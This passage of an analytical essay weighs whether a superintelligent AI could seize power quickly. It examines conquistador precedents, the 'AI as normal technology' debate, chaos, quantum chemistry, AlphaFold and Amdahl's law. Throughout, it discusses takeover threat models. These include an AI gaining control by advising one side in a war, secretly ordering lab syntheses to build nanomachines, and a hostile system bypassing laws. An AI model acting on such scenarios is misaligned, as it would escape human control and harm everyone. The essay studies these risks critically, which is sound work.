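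Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, makes a similar argument about existential risk ("x-risk") in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes almost entirely from the intelligence of other people, whose discoveries accumulated between Alice's time and his. On this view, a human-level AI without access to that store of knowledge would achieve almost nothing.

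But AI systems have access to much of humanity's knowledge through the text they learn from. Developers can also copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in far less time than it takes to educate a child. If one copy discovers something useful, it can share the discovery with all the others. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at working together. So the argument from culture offers little reassurance. It mainly shifts the worry from the intelligence of one system to the combined knowledge of many.

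Not all human knowledge is written down. Grace points out that a factory contains its builders' intellectual work, and that even the owner may not be able to explain all of that work. To go beyond existing knowledge, an AI also has to find out which of its new ideas are true, which may require experiments.

An AI's power also depends on the size of the group it has to outdo. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that it did not become drastically shorter when the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. She argues that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons than a whole society are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. This argument would not apply to a million such AIs.

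Grace allows for an exception where success depends on the best individual. If the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to difficulty nine, the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty ten overtakes all of humanity by being slightly better than the best mathematician. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof requires no materials or waiting.

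Differences among people suggest a weaker link between intelligence and power than the chimpanzee comparison does. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage but far short of world domination. She adds that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. The earnings figures are weak evidence about AI because each person with a high IQ has one body and the same twenty-four hours a day as everyone else, whereas an AI could run faster and in many copies. The gnat example depends on how success is defined. Legg and Hutter joked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success meant having the most offspring.

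### Scientists in Rome and explorers in the desert

Some cases separate intelligence from the things that usually come with it. If the ten best living scientists were sent to ancient Rome, they could not build an iPhone, however clever they were. They would need a chip factory, a power supply to run it, mines, refineries, thousands of trained workers and a government willing to organise all this. Even with everyone's help, the job would probably take most of a century.

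The scientists could not build an iPhone, but that is about the hardest thing anyone could ask them for. They could introduce printing, gunpowder, the telescope and the idea that boiling water prevents disease, all with materials the Romans had. If they learned Latin and found a patron, they might become the most powerful advisers in the empire within a decade. In terms of the toy case, they would see many options that the Romans did not.

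An AI today starts with much better equipment, since chip factories and commercial laboratories already exist. The comparison with Rome therefore overstates the difficulty of tasks that need only existing industry. But no existing factory can make molecular assemblers, so an AI trying to build them could be in much the same position as the scientists with their iPhone.

Some European explorers were about as intelligent as the local people but lacked their knowledge of the land. Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia and died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Towards the end, the explorers ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that was a local staple. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely. Wills wrote in his journal that he ate plenty and kept getting weaker. A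 third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

The local people at Cooper Creek did not need to understand vitamins, because they prepared the fern by a method that earlier generations had worked out. A clever newcomer could not easily have deduced that method by looking at the fern, which supports Chapman. The case does not show what a far better thinker would have done, but the explorers did not need genius to form a sensible plan, because they could have watched how their neighbours cooked. They had been on good enough terms with the local people to accept food from them, until Burke frightened the local people off with a pistol.

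### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew a more worrying lesson from history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he argues that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a large part of the world very quickly.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added its survivors to his army. He also allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. For the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him. In the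 Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize the region's strategic ports.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have succeeded. He suggests that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents had not. An AI with a similar advantage might not need nanobots or any other new physical technology. It could advise one group of people in a war against another and end up in charge of the winners.

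Critics, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, replied that Europeans conquered the Americas mainly because of smallpox and other infections, which he had left out. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war. By some estimates, smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and Barnett took this as further evidence, because Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

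Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that even if disease made the American empires 90% weaker, that would only turn odds of 10,000 to one into 1,000 to one. He added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to his essay, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

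Barnett's argument about the Americas is stronger than Kokotajlo's. A society that loses most of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to organise, so it may become far more than ten times weaker. Kokotajlo calculates as if strength were proportional to numbers, which he argues against in his own essay. Afonso's campaigns are still a good example of a small force beating larger ones without help from an epidemic, but he was taking ports, with ships and reinforcements from a kingdom.

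These conquests are also poor evidence about intelligence, because nobody has shown that the invaders were more intelligent than the people they defeated. The invaders had steel, ships, immunity and several generations' experience of seizing other people's land. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor closely resembled what Cortés had done thirteen years earlier. This fits Chapman's view that power comes from accumulated culture. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the advantage that experience gave the Spanish. That is plausible, but none of his three cases tests it. The cases do show that a small group can gain enormous physical capacity in two years by recruiting people who already have it.

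### Capability, power and "normal technology"

If power depends so much on allies, tools and institutions, people may be able to let AI become more capable without letting it become more powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think that talk of "intelligence" confuses capability, meaning what a system can do, with power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Humans gained the power to alter the climate by improving their knowledge and tools, while their biology hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool.

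Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of superintelligence into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable and try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems control. They reject fast takeoff, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

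They also doubt that machines can do much better than humans at most kinds of work. In slides on the paper, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess" and distinguishes tasks by what limits people. In chess the limit is computation, so machines could far surpass people. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, since there may be only so much better that a piece of writing can get. In medical research the limit is missing knowledge, which nobody can get just by thinking harder.

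A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that people must have got their technology from somewhere, and that intelligence is the obvious source. It also criticises comparing AI with "humans plus AI", because if any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team, AI can never surpass that team. In chess, teams of a person and a computer were once thought to be stronger than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

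This is a strong objection to the idea that people will always stay ahead by using AI as a tool, but a weaker one to the distinction between capability and power. A chess program that no longer needs its human partner still can't stop that partner from switching it off. Whether people could switch off a more general system depends on what they have let it control. There is some evidence for the reply here too, since the US military already uses AI and many people let it answer their messages. If organisations hand over control because it is convenient, the first step in Narayanan and Kapoor's account may happen without any AI forcing it.

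The reply also addresses the observation that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest. Presidents don't need to understand physics, because they can hire physicists. The reply concludes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, and that an AI could hire people too. This is true if the AI has money and someone will deal with it. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and that people may choose not to give AI systems the same standing.

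The two camps have since found some agreement. In November 2025 Kapoor and others published a joint essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. AI 2027 is a well-known forecast, co-written by Kokotajlo, of superintelligence within a few years. A year later Kapoor and Narayanan restated their own position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, when the three launched a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Those who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions as they are. The three place themselves in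 the missing quadrant, among people who take both seriously.

Much of this continues the 2025 essay, including the claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. But the emphasis has shifted. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They also treat finding a bottleneck as the start of an analysis. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for instance, the next question is whether anyone could speed them up, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers.

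The bottlenecks that slow economic change would not all slow a hostile AI equally. Laws, professional norms and cautious managers hold back a company that wants to sell a new drug, but a system acting in secret could ignore them. It would still have to wait for a chemical reaction that takes a week and obtain any machine it lacked. Physical limits therefore matter much more to the case for a rapid takeover than to the case for rapid economic change.

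## How much can be worked out without experiments

The second premise of the nanotechnology argument is that a sufficiently capable system could work out designs with few slow experiments. That depends partly on how much anyone could infer from existing data. If an AI could infer nearly everything, it could design an assembler inside a data centre and get it right first time. Otherwise it would have to test its ideas in the physical world, where people might notice.

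### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky made a well-known case for the power of inference in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. Over about seven weeks they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Another arrives ten years later, then another. For the aliens who send them, the pictures are successive frames of a video, but Earth's best physicists have a decade to study each one. After a few frames, they understand much of the physics of the aliens' universe.

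The humans later get onto the aliens' internet and trick an alien into helping them make nanomachines, using the same mail-order plan as in Yudkowsky's chapter. The last stage begins with the aliens' first real conversation with the humans and takes half a billion years on Earth, which is three days for the aliens. The humans represent the superintelligence and the aliens represent us.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted a theoretical limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But within that limit, twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one possibility in a million, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

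A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that very few of those bits would have anything to do with gravity. Three positions of an apple give one acceleration, and checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. A constant acceleration would still fit many explanations, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship or ground that pulls on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

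Two apples falling side by side would, if anything, count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction accelerates each by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each would move just over a nanometre, about a dozen times the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. (The acceleration in titotal's post is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance protected from draughts to measure this force between objects in a laboratory.

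Probability theory makes the objection more precise. When new data arrive, the odds between two theories change according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability of the data under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose that in theory A gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, and in theory B it is constant. After a fall of one metre, their predictions for the apple's position differ by about 50 nanometres. Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by a nanometre at most. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the AI can't detect either difference in the video, however long it thinks. It could still prefer the simpler theory, but that is theory B, which is wrong.

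Astronomers could tell Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's because they had better data. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, though titotal gives the figure as 38. During an eclipse, astronomers also measured how much the Sun bends starlight.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the AI's hypotheses, perhaps behind Newton's theory. That is much more plausible, since mathematicians had described curved spaces before Einstein used them in his theory. But anyone who wants to build something has to know which hypothesis is true. titotal's sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the computer-generated world they showed.

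Yudkowsky's story even supports this point. After the first picture, the humans have two leading theories, and they need the second picture to rule one out. Later they read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens have done.

As titotal accepts, a real AI would be in a far better position than one with only three frames of video, because it could read about general relativity in an encyclopedia. The known laws of physics already cover almost everything a chemist or engineer deals with, so the harder problem is working out what those laws imply for a particular object.

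### Twelve bounces of a pinball

One obstacle is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts uses three games to show how much room there is for superhuman skill. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly. People are far from perfect at chess, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. But in pinball, nobody could plan more than a few bounces ahead, however intelligent they were.

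Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly prediction fails. The model has three round disks and a ball that bounces between them without friction. Each bounce magnifies an error in the ball's path as follows:

1. The ball hits a disk of radius R along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. The angle θ at which it strikes the surface satisfies b = R sin θ.
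2. A small error db in the path changes that angle by dθ = db ÷ (R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, dθ is at least db ÷ R.
3. The ball bounces off as light does from a mirror, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ.
4. By the time it has travelled a distance L to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2L × dθ, which is at least (2L ÷ R) × db.

If the disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart, 2L ÷ R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom.

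| Bounces | Minimum error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After twelve bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics, but this is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle would allow an error roughly ten million times smaller. This would extend the forecast only from twelve bounces to twenty-two, because each further bounce requires the starting position to be five times as precise, and 5¹⁰ is about ten million.

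A LessWrong reader objected in a comment on Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that a limit on prediction doesn't show a limit on how well someone can play. This is a good objection, and Heninger partly anticipated it, noting that professional players score well by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that brings it back, and stay away from the disks.

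Engineers design clocks and bridges so that small disturbances die away. A designer of molecular machines would presumably look for stable designs too, so chaos alone is a weak argument against nanotechnology. It is a better argument against any long plan that has to work without correction. A pinball player can see the ball and respond, but an AI that sends out instructions for a reaction in a beaker can't respond to what happens there unless a person or an instrument sends back measurements.

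### An extra day of hurricane warning

The weather is chaotic too, and AI has still made forecasts much better. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that would have taken about a decade at the previous rate of progress. The US National Hurricane Center counts the model among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, published by eNCA, 2026). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September it was predicting the paths of that year's storms more accurately than the center's official forecasts.

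Today's AI models forecast the weather using about 40 years of past data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched the present one, and the atmosphere almost never repeats itself that closely. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how one day's weather leads to the next.

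Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the models also benefit from leaving out detail. Their training data don't include small, fast movements of air, where errors grow most quickly. The models learn the average effect of those movements without tracking them. When the team tested four versions of a model called Pangu-Weather, the one that moved forward in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that used one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

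The traditional limit for a detailed weather forecast is about two weeks, but the true limit may be longer. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of a weather model called GraphCast until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method requires knowing the outcome in advance, and nobody has found a way to identify such starting conditions in time for a real forecast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at best, so many of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's faults.

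*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the 33 days. It tested four recent AI weather models and found that they do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. A forecast can therefore stay accurate for longer in such a model than in the real atmosphere.

The hurricane results are a reason to doubt claims that something can't be predicted because one method fails to predict it. They give much less support to the idea that an AI could do without observation. DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and almost 5,000 past storms, and physics-based models helped produce the data that AI weather models learn from. Every forecast also starts from fresh measurements. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can still "wildly flip" their predictions from one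 run to the next, so specialists compare them with each other and with observations from aircraft and satellites.

### Why chemists can't just solve the equation

Designing a molecular machine raises a different problem. Physicists have known the basic equation of chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, but solving it exactly takes an impractical amount of computation for all but the smallest systems.

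Electrons repel one another, so nobody can work out what each is doing separately. A complete description has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. If a chemist allows ten values for each of an electron's three coordinates, one electron has 10³ possible positions, two electrons have 10⁶ combinations of positions, and N electrons have 10³ᴺ. A water molecule has ten electrons, so describing it takes 10³⁰ numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

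Chemists therefore use approximations, and the most popular is density functional theory (DFT). It relies on a 1964 proof that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on their combined density at each point in space. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so describing it on the same coarse grid takes 1,000 numbers each for water and salt.

The proof shows that a formula linking density to energy exists, but it doesn't give the formula. Physicists have to approximate the part that accounts for how electrons avoid each other. The simplest approach treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to an even cloud. This works surprisingly well for many purposes but badly for others. For example, this simplest kind of DFT gives about half the true band gap for silicon. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry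 current, and it is crucial to transistors and LEDs.

A method called GW is usually much better at band gaps, though it can still be wrong by several per cent even for simple crystals. It also costs more. In a standard version of DFT, the work grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a typical version of GW it grows with the fourth power. For a computer that needs one minute for 100 electrons with DFT and 100 minutes with GW, the times would be roughly as follows:

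| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Programmers have found shortcuts for some large systems, but accuracy remains a problem. Molecules have to get over an energy barrier to react, and the reaction rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about fifty, and common versions of DFT are often off by that much. A designer could expect a step to take one second when it takes nearly a minute, or choose a reaction that turns out to be slower than an unwanted competing one. Simulations of tools for building things atom by atom rely on the same approximations.

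A superintelligence might find much better approximations. Nobody has shown that it couldn't, and the history of weather forecasting suggests that we shouldn't be very confident that it won't. Neural networks trained on quantum calculations already run far faster than the calculations, though they reproduce the errors in their training data. Today, chemists mostly use simulation to reduce thousands of candidate materials to a handful, which they then make and test. Better simulation would shorten that list and could sometimes reduce it to one. But for a plan with many new chemical steps, the designer would need that accuracy at every step.

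### What AlphaFold learned from

Protein folding is the best example of AI overcoming a computation that looked hopeless. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. Even in simplified models where the chain has to follow the lines of a grid, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems.

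In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and many of its predictions were roughly as accurate as the measurements.

AlphaFold needed to do well only on chains like natural proteins, which evolution has favoured for folding quickly and reliably. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among all possible chains, including ones that would never settle into a useful shape, and AlphaFold did not solve every such case.

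AlphaFold also had an enormous amount of experimental data to learn from. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. Many of those structures had each taken months or years to work out. AlphaFold also used huge collections of genetic sequences, which are in effect the results of tests run by natural selection. If two distant parts of a chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein.

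AlphaFold therefore supports the second premise in cases where many relevant measurements already exist. There, a good enough learner can replace years of laboratory work with a few minutes of computing. But there is no data on working molecular assemblers to learn from. An AI could learn a lot about proteins from existing data, which makes the first steps of Yudkowsky's mail-order plan more believable than the later ones. Even for proteins, knowing a molecule's shape is only part of knowing how it will behave as a moving part in a machine.

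### Mathematics and the limits of hardness arguments

Mathematics has none of these problems with data. A mathematical statement contains everything needed to determine its meaning, and a computer can check a finished proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

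The proof is strong evidence that AI can find ideas that the best mathematicians had missed for more than 150 years. It is much weaker evidence that AI could design a new machine without testing it. An engineer can prove that a design works in a mathematical model, but checking that the model matches the machine requires evidence from the physical world.

AI has also weakened some of the arguments that certain computations will always be too slow. Many of these arguments involve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three switches. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every condition, if there is one. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that cleverer methods could reduce the base of that exponential but could not avoid exponential growth.

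On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A computer had checked the proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 2^o(n) in the title is a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and have now lost that support.

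The claim that a superintelligence could never do a certain calculation because it would take exponential time therefore no longer has a foundation if it rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it rests only on a problem being NP-hard, the proof of NP-hardness still stands, but whether any NP-hard problem has a reasonably fast method depends on P versus NP, which remains open. Most experts have long expected that no such method exists, but many of them also expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be true.

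The refutation doesn't make hard problems easy in practice. For example, a method that took 2^(n ÷ log₂ n) steps would be slower than any polynomial-time method but faster than any exponential-time one. For a puzzle with 1,000 switches, it would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ steps, or around 51,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. Conversely, an NP-hard problem can be easy in the cases that matter, as AlphaFold showed with natural proteins.

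### Facts that no dataset contains

A faster algorithm can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded. Textbooks give the properties of pure silicon, but a real piece contains impurities. Adding just one phosphorus atom for every hundred million silicon atoms makes pure silicon conduct electricity more than ten thousand times as well at room temperature. Even with a complete theory of physics, an AI couldn't predict how well a particular piece would conduct unless someone had measured its impurities.

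Every laboratory has facts that may be impossible to work out from existing data. A bottle of solvent may have absorbed some water, a surface may have a crack a few atoms wide, or a parcel of proteins may have spent the afternoon in a hot van. Yudkowsky allows for this in his account of the theoretical limit in *That Alien Message*, where he says that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. For example, the whole internet may contain nothing that correlates with the temperature inside that van.

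A careful designer would try to make such facts matter less. Living cells keep working in dirty, changing surroundings, so an AI might copy their tolerance for error. It could also order several versions of a design. Suppose a plan depends on 20 local conditions and the AI has a 95% chance of guessing each one correctly. Its chance of guessing all of them correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it orders ten versions that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 99%.

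The chances would not be independent, because one false belief about the chemistry could ruin all ten versions. Yudkowsky's beaker plan also has several stages, each building the machinery for the next. To send the right instructions for the second stage, the AI would have to find out which of the first ten vials had worked, so it would be running an experiment.

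## How much faster a project goes when only the thinking speeds up

If an AI can work out most of a design from existing data but still has to run some tests, the second premise also requires those tests to be quick, because the fastest takeover scenarios allow only days or weeks for them. How much time faster thinking saves depends first on how much of the project's time was spent thinking.

### The bottleneck formula

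Call the length of a project 1, and let s be the share of that time that goes on thinking. The rest, 1 − s, goes on everything else, such as waiting for parcels or growing cells. If thinking becomes k times faster, it takes s ÷ k, while the rest takes as long as before. The new length is (1 − s) + s ÷ k, so the project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

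| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up 30% of a project's time, the project still takes 70% as long when the thinking is instant. A project that is 90% thinking can go at most ten times as fast, and making the thinking a hundred times faster is enough to make the project about nine times as fast.

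The formula assumes that the project still needs the same tests and that each takes as long as before. It also assumes that thinking and testing happen one after the other. If a biologist thinks while her cells grow, faster thinking may save no time. The formula is simple arithmetic for a fixed plan, but a much better thinker would probably choose a different plan.

In Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario, the laboratories take 72 hours to deliver. If the AI needs ten deliveries, each designed using the results of the previous one, it waits a month, and a hundred would take most of a year. Yudkowsky's estimate of about a week therefore depends on one or two deliveries being enough to produce a working machine, which then builds the rest in the beaker.

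### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, attacked an early version of this scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. The experiments that would supply it take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than real cells grow, but someone has to check them against real cells, which means waiting for the cells to grow. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

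Particle physics is a good example of how progress can depend on physical work as well as thinking. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists confirmed that it exists in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. Thinking alone had still produced something new, since the theorists had told the experimenters what to look for.

Kelly also told his readers that they could relax, but that doesn't follow from his argument. He accepted that AI would probably speed up discovery significantly. If an AI needed two years of laboratory work to build a dangerous technology, he would be right that it couldn't happen the next day, but people would still have a serious problem.

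In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly added imagination, perseverance and intuition to the things that intelligence needs. These are weaker examples than data and experiments, because software doesn't get bored and a superintelligence would presumably have plenty of imagination.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, developed a more careful version of this idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking how much a task would benefit from a little more intelligence, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". More intelligence may not help if something else is limiting the task, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei listed five things that could hold a very intelligent system back.

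| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Find a test in a dish that replaces one on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little, in general |
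| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expected these factors to matter most at first, but thought intelligence would find ways round many of them over time. He guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, but open to getting 1,000 years of it in five to ten. One reason to treat these similar rates differently is that each line of research may need several years of tests in sequence. If so, none could finish in one year, but thousands could finish together once those years had passed.

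Amodei also gave evidence that a lack of ideas often holds biology back. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. He noted that a small number of researchers make most such discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. This is a good answer to Kelly's suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science.

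Amodei still uses this framework, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to feel safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated that the physical world may slow AI down. But he also imagined a country of 50 million AI geniuses and thought they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, partly because they could control existing robots.

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected AI's effects on the world to be "extremely fast, but not instant", and gave the example of the Covid vaccine, which took a year and a half to reach everyone.

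Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law in that interview and again at a press briefing in May. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% full-time and become ten times as productive. The formula gives the same tenfold speedup when s = 0.9 and thinking speed is unlimited. He still expects about a century of medical progress in ten years, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

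### Would it have to work first time?

Critics of the nanotechnology scenario often argue that no one gets a completely new kind of machine to work on the first try. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made a similar point about rockets in a discussion with his readers. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than people can, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation has to leave things out, and only a physical test can show whether they mattered. A supplier might also give the wrong specifications for a part.

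One reader replied that builders design skyscrapers using existing data and simulations, rather than by watching prototypes collapse, and that new designs work the first time. The reader asked why, if careful planning can reduce the number of tests to one, more planning couldn't reduce it to none.

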